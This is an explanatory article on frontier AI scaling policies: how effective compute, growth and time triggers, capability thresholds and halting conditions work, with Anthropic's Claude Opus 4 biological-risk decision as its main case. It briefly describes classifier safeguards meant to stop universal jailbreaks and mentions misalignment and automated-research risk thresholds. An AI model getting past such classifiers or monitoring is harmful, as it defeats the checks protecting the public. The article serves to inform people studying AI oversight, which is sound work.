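# How AI safety policies define the pace of scaling and act on it

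## What is a scaling policy, and what does the pace of scaling mean?

A scaling policy is a document in which an AI company sets out which abilities would make one of its models dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do when a model has them. Some companies call theirs a "frontier safety policy" or "framework". The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Companies wrote the first ones in 2023, when language models were still mostly chat programs, to prepare for dangers that did not exist yet but might arrive quickly. All of these documents deal with how quickly that might happen, but they use "pace", "rate" and "acceleration" for several different things.

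### Scaling and effective compute

Developers get more capable models by training them with more computation ("compute"), more data and better algorithms. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023), Anthropic's chief executive, told governments that growth in available compute ultimately drove AI's rapid progress, and he put that growth at eightfold a year. He added that the general trend is predictable but the arrival of particular skills, including dangerous ones, is not. A developer can therefore know roughly how much better its next model will be, but it has to test the model to find out whether it could help someone build a biological weapon.

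Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its scaling policy, used "scaling" to mean any broad increase in capability that comes from more training compute or better algorithms. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, also counts new tools, better prompting and fine-tuning, which is extra training of an existing model on selected material. Under METR's definition, a company can scale without training a new model from scratch.

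Policy writers use effective compute to put better algorithms and bigger computers on one scale. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for the efficiency of the training method. Suppose a developer trained last year's model with 100 units of compute, and this year uses 300 units and a method twice as efficient as last year's. The new model's effective compute is 600 units, six times last year's, although the developer used only three times as much computation.

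Anthropic defined effective compute in 2023 as roughly the compute that training a model would have taken without any improvement in technique. It can't be measured directly, so Anthropic inferred it from results such as cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In principle, the developer plots loss against compute for models trained by the old method, then finds the compute at which that curve reaches the new model's loss. That amount is the new model's effective compute. This method works less well for improvements that come after the main training run. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still counted those in calendar months because it had no metric for their effect.

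Gains of this kind multiply, which makes "twice as fast" mean something larger than it sounds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, includes a worked example. Let compute grow 3× over some period and algorithmic efficiency also grow 3×, so that effective compute grows 9×. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such periods into one, and two periods of 9× make 81×, not 18×. In logarithms it is simpler:

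growth in log(effective compute) = growth in log(compute) + growth in log(efficiency)

The pace is that sum per year. Doubling the pace squares the factor by which effective compute grows each year. If the period in the example is a year, effective compute doubles about every 3.8 months at the normal pace and about every 1.9 months at the doubled pace.

### Where the policies came from

In 2023, METR was still called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic's first policy took effect on September 19, 2023, and Anthropic thanked Christiano and ARC Evals for the framework behind it. ARC Evals published its own account of the idea a week later. OpenAI released its own policy in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

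That same month the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below agreed thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published policies by December 2025. Nine of them contain thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

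The central rule of a scaling policy is that if a model has a dangerous ability the policy names, the company must have the safeguards the policy requires in place before it deploys that model or trains a more powerful one. If the safeguards are not ready, the company delays deployment or training until they are.

Policy writers call the stated level of ability a capability threshold and anything that sets off a required action a trigger. METR gave the example of a model that could walk would-be terrorists through laboratory protocols. In that example, the developer should not deploy the model, even internally, unless it is confident that no user could get such help from it. The developer would also need to be confident that no malicious actor could steal the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Without that confidence, it should secure the weights as well as it can and build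 no further models with that ability until its security improves.

METR hoped that people who disagreed about the danger could still agree on such a rule, because development would halt only if the worrying abilities appeared. As METR said at the time, the rule depends on tests that can tell whether they have appeared, and that has turned out to be a weak point. After two and a half years of practice, Anthropic (2026) found its preset levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. Models had come close to some of them, and no one could say whether they had crossed them.

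The if-then rule does not limit how fast a company scales. A company could scale ten times faster than before and still comply, provided its tests and safeguards were ready in time. Pace therefore matters under such a policy only relative to something else, and the policies offer several points of comparison.

### The senses of "pace"

In its plainest sense, the pace of scaling is the growth of inputs, meaning how fast a company adds compute, with or without an adjustment for better methods. Anthropic's 2023 policy used the adjusted measure when it promised to test models for dangerous abilities at "every 4x increase in effective compute". In the example above, the six-fold increase in effective compute would have required a test, but the three-fold increase in raw compute alone would not have.

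Growth of capabilities, meaning what models can do, is different from growth of inputs. Developers measure capabilities with benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and sometimes combine the results into a single score, a capabilities index. Anthropic is referring to this kind of growth when it writes of keeping risk low through "a period of rapid advances in AI capabilities". Inputs and capabilities usually rise together, but in 2026 they diverged. In November METR reported on an investigation inside Anthropic, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarised. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so tracking compute alone would not have revealed the change.

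METR attributed most of that speed-up to AI itself. Acceleration that comes from AI systems doing AI research is the sense that has caused the most trouble, and the usual phrase for it is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic applied the phrase to "the rate of effective scaling" in 2025 and to the pace of AI progress in 2026, and in both years it made such acceleration a threshold in its own right. This is harder to establish than a trend alone, because it also requires showing that AI caused the speed-up, and more staff or more chips could produce the same one.

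The pace of scaling is also easy to confuse with researcher productivity, meaning how much more work people get done with AI help. Anthropic amended its policy in April 2026 because readers could not tell whether "doubling" referred to productivity or, as Anthropic intended, to the rate of progress in capabilities. The two can differ widely. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that it made them around 12 times as productive, by their own informal estimates, while the models' scores rose at roughly double the old rate. Some of the difference may come from employees overestimating their productivity. But even if each researcher did produce 12 times as much, progress need not speed up by the same factor if, for example, experiments still had to wait for computers.

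Pace can also mean a company's speed relative to its rivals. Anthropic uses the word this way when it warns that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In this sense, a company can fall behind even while it is improving faster than it ever has.

The last speed is that of safety work, and all the others have to be compared with it. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause "if model scaling outpaces our safety progress". Safety work is slow and hard to speed up. Anthropic first set out its ASL-3 safeguards, a package of measures against the theft of model weights and catastrophic misuse, in September 2023, and switched them on in May 2025. At the eightfold yearly growth that Amodei quoted, available compute would have risen 32-fold over those twenty months. The twenty months somewhat overstate how long the safety work took,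 because Anthropic was also waiting for a model that needed the safeguards.

Testing also lags behind model development. Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory to find out whether its models help people do dangerous biology, and noted that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Legislation is even slower. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models crossed its thresholds, but reported in 2026 that safety had yet to gain much support at the US federal level, despite some new transparency laws.

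### Two ways of going too fast

People who say that AI development is moving too fast may mean that a hazard will arrive before the safeguards against it are ready. The natural remedy is for the developer to slow down, or to put more effort into safety until it catches up. People may also mean that companies are in a race, each going faster than it would like for fear of falling behind. In that case, a company that slows down alone may only give the lead to someone less careful, so the remedy has to be a rule that binds everyone. For a single company holding a model whose safeguards are not finished, the first concern is a reason to stop, but the second implies that stopping alone could make things worse.

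Both senses were present from the beginning. METR's 2023 proposal has a section on what happens if cautious developers slow down and others "rush forward". METR suggested that a policy might let a company keep scaling in that situation if it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger and told its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Otherwise the policy used the hazard sense, and the company would pause whatever its competitors did.

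By 2026, both senses of pace appear in one document, Anthropic's current policy. In the introduction, pace is something a careful company loses influence over by slowing down. Anthropic explains there that it no longer promises to meet its strictest safety standards alone, because pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace and leave the world less safe. It concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. A few pages later, the policy also treats a fast pace as dangerous in itself. It lists a doubled rate of AI progress among its capability thresholds because such a speed-up could very quickly bring on every other threat in the policy.

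The pace of scaling can be both a result of a race and a hazard, which makes it harder for a company to decide what to do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) argues that companies should take the race into account. Karnofsky helped METR develop the original idea and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. He says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies, and that he does not want responsible companies to slow down when others won't. He says the policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards and try out practices that regulators could later adopt. He also doubts that a lone pause would persuade anyone. A company may lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can show that they are dangerous, and if it stops in between, outsiders will probably think it is raising a false alarm.

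The problem with this reasoning is that every developer can use it at once. If each one measures its own caution against the least careful competitor, none has a reason to be the first to take more care. In a footnote to its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the background risk against which it judged its own, saying it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

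## How do capability thresholds trigger safeguards?

A company applies the if-then rule of a scaling policy in several steps, most of which require judgement. Biological weapons are the best example. The threshold there is a level of ability, regardless of how quickly a model reaches it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have acted on it.

### From a threat to a test

A threat model describes who might use an AI model to do harm, how they might do it, and what stops them today. Anthropic first acted on its biological threshold in May 2025, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The policy required Anthropic to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and most damaging threats, and that it had not left out any other threat that carried substantial risk.

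For biology, Anthropic worried mainly about pandemics, and about people with at most an undergraduate science degree or similar training. Making a weapon takes a lot of knowledge and skill, and such people would probably get stuck at one or more difficult steps. Biosecurity experts told the company that most of the danger lay in long projects in which someone repeatedly consults the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) therefore excludes single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin, from the intended scope of the safeguards.

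The threshold defines how much help from a model is too much. A model reaches Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. METR quotes OpenAI's equivalent threshold, "High", which a model reaches if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Both companies compare that help with what people could do using the tools of a fixed year, 2021 for OpenAI and 2023 for Anthropic. If they compared each model only with the one before it, a long series of small improvements might never cross the threshold.

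Nobody can test such a threshold directly, because that would mean asking untrained people to build a biological weapon. Companies use substitute tests, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 divides into two kinds. A rule-out test is a task that any model above the threshold should manage, so a model that fails it is below the threshold. Passing is much weaker evidence, since a model can do one part of a project well and fail at another. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. It requires reliable performance on hard, realistic tasks and usually involves trials with people, which makes it slow and expensive. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

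The most elaborate test that Anthropic reported was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, with margins of 11 to 13 percentage points either way. Opus 4 raised the score by a factor of 2.53. Anthropic's analysis put acceptable risk at 2.8× or below and significant additional risk at 5× or above, so the Opus 4 result was within the acceptable range. Anthropic still thought it was too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold.

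The internet group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4×, short of 5×. By that measure, the trial could give some reassurance about a model but could not show that it was dangerous. Writing a plan is also a weak substitute for carrying one out, which takes materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill.

Results differed on other tests. Two long virology tasks required models to work as agents through the design steps and laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling the threshold out, scores above 80% as ruling it in, and scores in between as requiring more testing. Over five attempts, Opus 4 reached 83% on one task and 72% on the other. It outperformed experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of Anthropic's cutoff of 27 and slightly worse than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Even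 Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert average on a virology test with images, so that test was no longer very informative. Deloitte's specialists questioned Opus 4 over three days and found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had one team run the tests and report the results, and a second team criticise the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then made the decision. To be cautious, the testers gave them the highest score that any version of the model had reached during training.

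Anthropic released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 without them. It did not base this decision on the scores alone. Sonnet 4 had scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, which also put it between the two lines, but Anthropic concluded from all the evidence that it was below the threshold. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could not rule it out.

In its announcement, Anthropic called the move proactive and noted that its policy allowed stronger protections than it was sure it needed. But the policy also left it little choice, because Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. The same rule applied one level up, where Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 safeguards. That was easier because the model could not consistently do the harder biological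 design tasks.

The main ASL-3 defence against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences on question after question. It focused on these because a long weapons project would need one. The company also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, and planned to repair its classifiers within days or weeks of learning of one. Outside testers had already found a few jailbreaks that might work, and Anthropic expected the first version of its classifiers to have faults.

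Anthropic put in place more than 100 security controls to protect model weights from theft. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out and would be more likely to be caught. The controls were meant to stop criminals, terrorists and other attackers without the resources of a state. Anthropic did not claim that they would stop a government that targeted it.

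OpenAI was in the same position two months later, when it was about to launch ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks such as booking travel for users. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it had activated the safeguards as a precaution. It later treated its GPT-5 reasoning model the same way and gave the same reason.

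So both companies first used their strictest biological safeguards to date without having found that a model needed them. This was reasonable, because unnecessary safeguards would use some extra computing and block some harmless questions, while releasing a dangerous model without them could have contributed to a pandemic. Until then, the companies could justify releasing their models by arguing that they were too weak to help a would-be attacker much. But now the case for release depended on the safeguards working, which the public had to take on trust.

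### Neither ruled out nor ruled in

A company choosing its own safeguards does the same thing whether it has shown that a model is dangerous or has only failed to show that it is safe. The difference matters much more to everyone else, because a government asked to restrict a whole industry will want evidence of danger, and a company's failure to rule danger out is not very strong evidence.

Anthropic described this problem in February 2026 as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but these tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. This uncertainty also weakened Anthropic's case for action by other companies and governments. That same month, Anthropic wrote that it was also becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research,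 and that this took more subjective judgement than it liked.

Anthropic called the zone of ambiguity one part of a "structural challenge" to its original policy. The other parts were a political climate hostile to regulation and requirements at the higher levels that a single company could hardly meet. The harm comes from the combination. Treating an uncertain model as dangerous was practical at ASL-3, but Anthropic pointed to a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers is not currently possible. A company that must assume the worst, and cannot build the safeguards this requires, would have to stop because of inconclusive tests. That gives it a strong incentive to conclude that its model has not crossed the threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research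 organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic itself used this incentive as an argument for rewriting the policy.

Anthropic stopped listing in advance the safeguards that future models would need. It could have kept the old design and made the higher levels easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat the purpose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead recommends that at each threshold a developer make a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. This leaves room for better tests and safeguards, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to say that a company has broken its rules. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

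The thresholds have also changed. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote the one for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company documents, the earlier wording was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace the human experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to such weapons. With the model's help, a well-resourced team (for example, one with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes) would have to be able to get from design to use without recruiting the leading specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred. The weapon must also be capable of doing at least as much harm as COVID-19.

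ConductAtlas records that Anthropic presented this change as a clarification, and the new text is more exact about who the attackers are and how much harm they could do. It also looks like a higher bar. A model that made an expert team much more effective without replacing any of its experts might have crossed the old threshold, but it would not cross the new one. In the 2025 policy, a model could cross the corresponding threshold for state weapons programmes by "substantially accelerating existing processes". The new threshold is also not obviously easier to test. A company cannot let a team develop a new pathogen to see whether the model can replace a specialist, so it will again depend on substitute tests, with the same gap between ruling a capability out and ruling it in.

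### When the safeguards are not ready

The 2025 policy also covered what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not put in place at once. Anthropic could first use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers, sending questions in a dangerous field to a weaker model, or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those measures were not enough, it would withdraw the model from use until the protections against misuse were ready, and if it could not secure the weights, it would delete them. Anthropic thought it would rarely have to take either step.

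It also promised not to train another model at least as capable until its security was good enough. It would compare the new model's capabilities with the old one's during training to know when to stop. Only the protections against theft had to be ready. Training could continue while the classifiers were unfinished, presumably because an outside attacker cannot use an unreleased model without stealing it.

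This is where speed comes in, although the threshold does not mention it. Suppose a company expects to reach the threshold in twelve months and needs ten months to finish its safeguards. It has two months to spare. If its models then improve twice as fast, they reach the threshold after six months, and the company has to wait for four. In general:

waiting time = time needed for safeguards − time until the threshold

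A company waits only if its safeguards will take longer to prepare than its models will take to reach the capability threshold. Faster scaling shortens the time to the threshold but not the time needed to prepare safeguards, unless safety work speeds up too. Anthropic's original promise to pause if scaling outpaced its safety progress follows the same rule. Williams and Freund note that people disagree about how firm the promise was, and Anthropic dropped it in 2026.

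Testing also takes up some of the available time. Anthropic found that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. Tests therefore take longest when a fast-moving company has the least time for them. Anthropic dealt with this in 2025 by preparing safeguards early. It released Sonnet 3.7 in February after finding it sufficiently far below the biological threshold, but thought that "given the pace of progress" its next models might not be. It then decided to put its next top model under stronger protections even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. That model, Opus 4, came out three months after Sonnet 3.7. If Anthropic had waited for a clear result before building the safeguards, it would have had to delay the release or go ahead without them.

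Under the 2025 policy, if tests showed that a model was just below the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could choose to limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until the ASL-3 measures were in place. This option applied only if the company could establish where the model stood relative to the threshold.

### What the policies say about halting

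Anthropic's current policy has no general rule requiring the company to stop when its safeguards fall short. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. In other cases, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" but does not commit to it. For ordinary biological weapons, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 but does not say it would halt if they stopped working.

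The other companies' conditions vary a good deal. METR collected their wording as it stood in December 2025.

| Company | Deployment | Development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Does not deploy a "High" model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Halts at the more severe "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Goes ahead if it judges the remaining risk acceptable | Applies the same test |
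| Meta | Does not release a "high" risk model | Stops at "critical" risk that it cannot mitigate |
| Microsoft | Pauses if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk | Pauses on the same condition |
| Amazon | Does not deploy without appropriate safeguards | No halting condition |
| xAI | Requires the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | No halting condition |
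| G42 | Restricts deployment if it cannot reach the required protections | Pauses if it cannot reach the required security |

Microsoft's condition is the broadest, covering any risk identified while applying its policy, at any stage. OpenAI's is definite about the Critical level, which in biology means that a model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. Below that level, OpenAI's policy restricts deployment but lets development continue under security controls, and its leadership makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Google DeepMind lists examples of what would make a risk acceptable, including security that matches what others apply to similar models. A company could meet that condition even if security were poor across the industry. Only xAI gives a number,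 but it measures how often the model answers, so a model with very dangerous knowledge could pass if it refused reliably.

In almost every case, the company that wants to continue also decides whether it has to stop. The law has so far changed this only a little. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds and to review their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the provisions that METR quotes do not specify when a developer must halt. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further, as signatories agree to continue developing or offering a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. They must also act in advance if they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, and how soon that happens depends on how fast their models are improving.

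## How do companies decide when a model must be tested?

A company can respond to a dangerous ability only once it knows about it, so a scaling policy also needs a rule for when to test. Waiting to test until a model is ready for sale is too late for some dangers, because a thief could steal a partly trained model and employees may already be using a new model internally. Constant testing is impractical because thorough tests are slow and expensive. The first policies therefore relied on growth triggers, which require tests when effective compute has risen by a set multiple, and time triggers, which require them after a set number of months.

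### The first rules

Anthropic's 2023 policy required testing whenever a model's effective compute grew fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came three months later and set a smaller multiple. METR's August 2024 comparison quotes OpenAI's promise to test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that it was "aiming" to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. METR said all three companies also test at regular intervals, but the OpenAI passage it quotes does not give a number of months.

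Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponded to a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger. This fits the usual practice of enlarging a model and its training data in proportion. Computation then rises with the square of the model's size, and the square root of six is about 2.45.

### How often a growth trigger fires

If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, it grows by a factor of *g*ᵗ in *t* years. A trigger set at a multiple of *k* fires when *g*ᵗ = *k*, which gives:

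interval in years = ln(*k*) / ln(*g*)

Anthropic roughly estimated growth of 35-fold a year for 2018 to 2024. At that rate, a fourfold trigger is reached every ln 4 / ln 35 = 1.386 / 3.555 = 0.39 years, or about 4.7 months. If the pace doubles, the yearly factor becomes 35², or 1,225, and the interval falls to about 2.3 months. Doubling the pace halves the interval for any trigger multiple.

| Increase in effective compute | Use in the early policies | Time at 35-fold a year | Time at double that pace |
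|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | OpenAI's trigger | 2.3 months | 1.2 months |
| 4× | Anthropic's trigger | 4.7 months | 2.3 months |
| 6× | Google DeepMind's trigger and Anthropic's safety buffer | 6.0 months | 3.0 months |

Unlike a time trigger, a growth trigger therefore adjusts to the pace of scaling. At the 35-fold annual rate, effective compute grows 2.4× in three months. At double the pace it grows 5.9×, so a company that tested only every three months would allow more than twice as much growth between tests.

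Anthropic used both kinds of trigger, and whichever came first set the date of the next test. Under the 2023 rules, the three-month trigger would normally have come first, because effective compute would have had to grow more than 256-fold a year (fourfold each quarter) to reach the fourfold trigger sooner. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months, which lowered that threshold to 16-fold a year. At the 35-fold rate, the growth trigger would then come first, so it mattered much more whether Anthropic could measure effective compute properly.

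### The safety buffer

A model can become dangerous between tests. To allow for this, Anthropic designed its tests in 2023 to give a warning before a model reached the level of ability it was worried about. It aimed for a gap between the warning and that level equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute.

The buffer between the warning level and the real threshold had to be larger than the testing interval. Suppose a model falls just short of the warning level, so training continues. The next test comes when effective compute has grown fourfold, which puts the model at almost four times the warning level. The real threshold is at six times the warning level, so effective compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 (6/4) before reaching it. Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could safely continue while its staff ran the tests.

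The formula also gives the warning time. At 35-fold growth the whole buffer lasts about six months, but in this worst case the company has only the last factor of 1.5, which lasts about six weeks, or three weeks at double the pace. Anthropic's 2025 policy said that full testing and the decision that followed should ideally take about a month. Six weeks would be enough for that, but with only three weeks the model could cross the threshold before the company finished testing it, unless the company paused training.

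All of this assumes smooth growth, but companies train models in separate runs of very different sizes. A 100-day run might use ten times the effective compute of a previous model that was just short of the warning level. If effective compute builds up evenly, the new model passes the warning level around day 10, is due for a test on day 40 and reaches the real threshold on day 60. That leaves the company 20 days to finish its tests, however slow the yearly trend may be.

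A model is also hard to test during a training run. As Anthropic pointed out, its performance may not rise in step with compute, and it has not yet had the fine-tuning that brings out many of its abilities. Anthropic planned to give partly trained models some fine-tuning for the tests and to rely on the buffer for the rest. If Anthropic found that a model had already passed the next safety level, it would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. The company would then revise the policy, for example by testing more often.

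The buffer's main weakness was that companies had no reliable way to measure it. To show that a test leaves a six-fold buffer, a company has to predict how the score will change with six times the effective compute, before it has trained such a model. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer. It could not predict scores confidently, so it had relied on rough predictions and what it had observed. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need proper numerical predictions later.

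In the policy it published with that review, Anthropic replaced the sixfold figure with informal forecasts of how much a model's results would improve before the next round of tests. This was more honest about the state of the science, but Anthropic no longer specified how much warning was enough.

### The lapses of 2024

The same review found that Anthropic had finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline. At 35-fold growth, effective compute rises by about 3% in three days, so the delay hardly mattered. Anthropic said its staff had used the time to get better at elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability) and that this had improved the tests. In the changelog to its current policy, Anthropic explains that it moved to a six-month interval because the three-month one had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods.

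In a more serious lapse, some of the tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model try a task several times and keeping the best answer, or prompting it to reason step by step. A company that omits these techniques can meet every deadline and still underestimate what its models can do. Anthropic thought a large underestimate was unlikely, and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically.

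Longer intervals between tests leave more time for careful work, but they also let models change more. If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, it rises 5.9× in six months, which is nearly all of the old safety buffer. The fourfold trigger was supposed to require a test before then.

### What a growth trigger can miss

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It solved 64% of the problems on the company's internal coding test, in which a model has to understand a body of software and then fix a bug or add a feature. Claude 3 Opus, previously Anthropic's most capable model, had solved 38%. Anthropic nevertheless stated that the improvement did not reach the fourfold trigger, so the policy did not require the full set of tests.

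The multiple may have been too large, and effective compute may also have been the wrong thing to measure. Anthropic originally measured effective compute by how well a model predicted text, and a modest gain in prediction can come with a large gain in a particular skill. A gain in writing software without supervision was especially awkward to miss, because Anthropic was testing its models for dangerous forms of autonomy.

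By 2025 Anthropic had tied the measure more closely to the dangers. It first ran a quick preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo comprehensive testing. A model qualified if its gain on automated tests in relevant fields, such as coding and science, was equivalent to at least a 4× increase in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Otherwise it needed no further tests, although the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order them. Because each model was compared with the last one to be fully tested, a company could not avoid testing by taking a series of small steps.

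Anthropic said in a footnote that how to measure effective compute is an open research question and that it might replace the metric. Measurement is difficult partly because developers often train a small model for much longer than is efficient, since a small model is cheaper to run. Suppose this takes three times the computation of a larger, efficiently trained model with the same abilities. If a company adjusts the computation it used only for better algorithms, the small model has three times the effective compute of the larger one. If it works backwards from performance, the two models have the same effective compute. Anthropic's 2025 definition points to the second method, since it defines an increase by the improvement in performance. But two companies that both test after a fourfold increase in effective compute could test at different times if they calculate it differently.

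Reasoning models, which developers train mostly by reinforcement learning to work through a question before answering, made the problem worse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training, and that OpenAI was releasing better models more often as a result. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later, so its benefits would mostly have fallen under the six-month rule, just as they were becoming a major source of progress.

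A model can also become more capable without any training if its user pays for it to think longer. The weights and training compute stay the same, so a growth trigger does not fire. Testers have to decide how much computation to allow, and if they allow too little, they may miss an ability that a wealthier attacker could draw out. OpenAI says it tests with the highest-capability settings and the best available supporting software, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

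In 2023, Anthropic's definition of a dangerous model counted anything the model could do after extra work costing less than 1% of what training cost. In 2024 Anthropic also dropped fixed figures of this kind, saying that new research could make specific methods outdated. Its testers now had to match the efforts that a real adversary might make. This standard is closer to the actual danger, but it leaves the testers to decide how much effort that takes.

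### What replaced the multiples

Anthropic dropped its fourfold trigger when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the risks from all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and includes test results for each. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

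A similar rule applies to models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed. That determination may come some time after the model acquired the relevant abilities. The policy sets deadlines for publication but does not require testing at any particular point during training.

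If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, it could grow by up to 5.9× between two Risk Reports. If the pace doubled, it could grow by up to 35×, as much as in a year at the old rate. The separate analyses should prevent gaps that large for publicly released models. For internal models, much depends on whether Anthropic quickly notices that one has become more dangerous.

OpenAI dropped its twofold trigger in 2025 and tied testing mainly to deployment. OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing report on its safeguards already covers the risk. Besides every frontier model it plans to release, the examples include:

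- agents that greatly extend what its systems can do, even if only its own staff use them
- existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, such as when OpenAI releases the weights
- small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

The last of these depends on someone noticing the improvement first.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model to keep up with more frequent releases. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI can then order a slower "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or questioning by experts. The framework also covers a model still in development if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that it could pose a severe risk before release. OpenAI then chooses a suitable point during training to test it. This could be better than testing at a fixed multiple if the forecasts are good, but a model that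 surprises its developer is the most likely to go without an early test.

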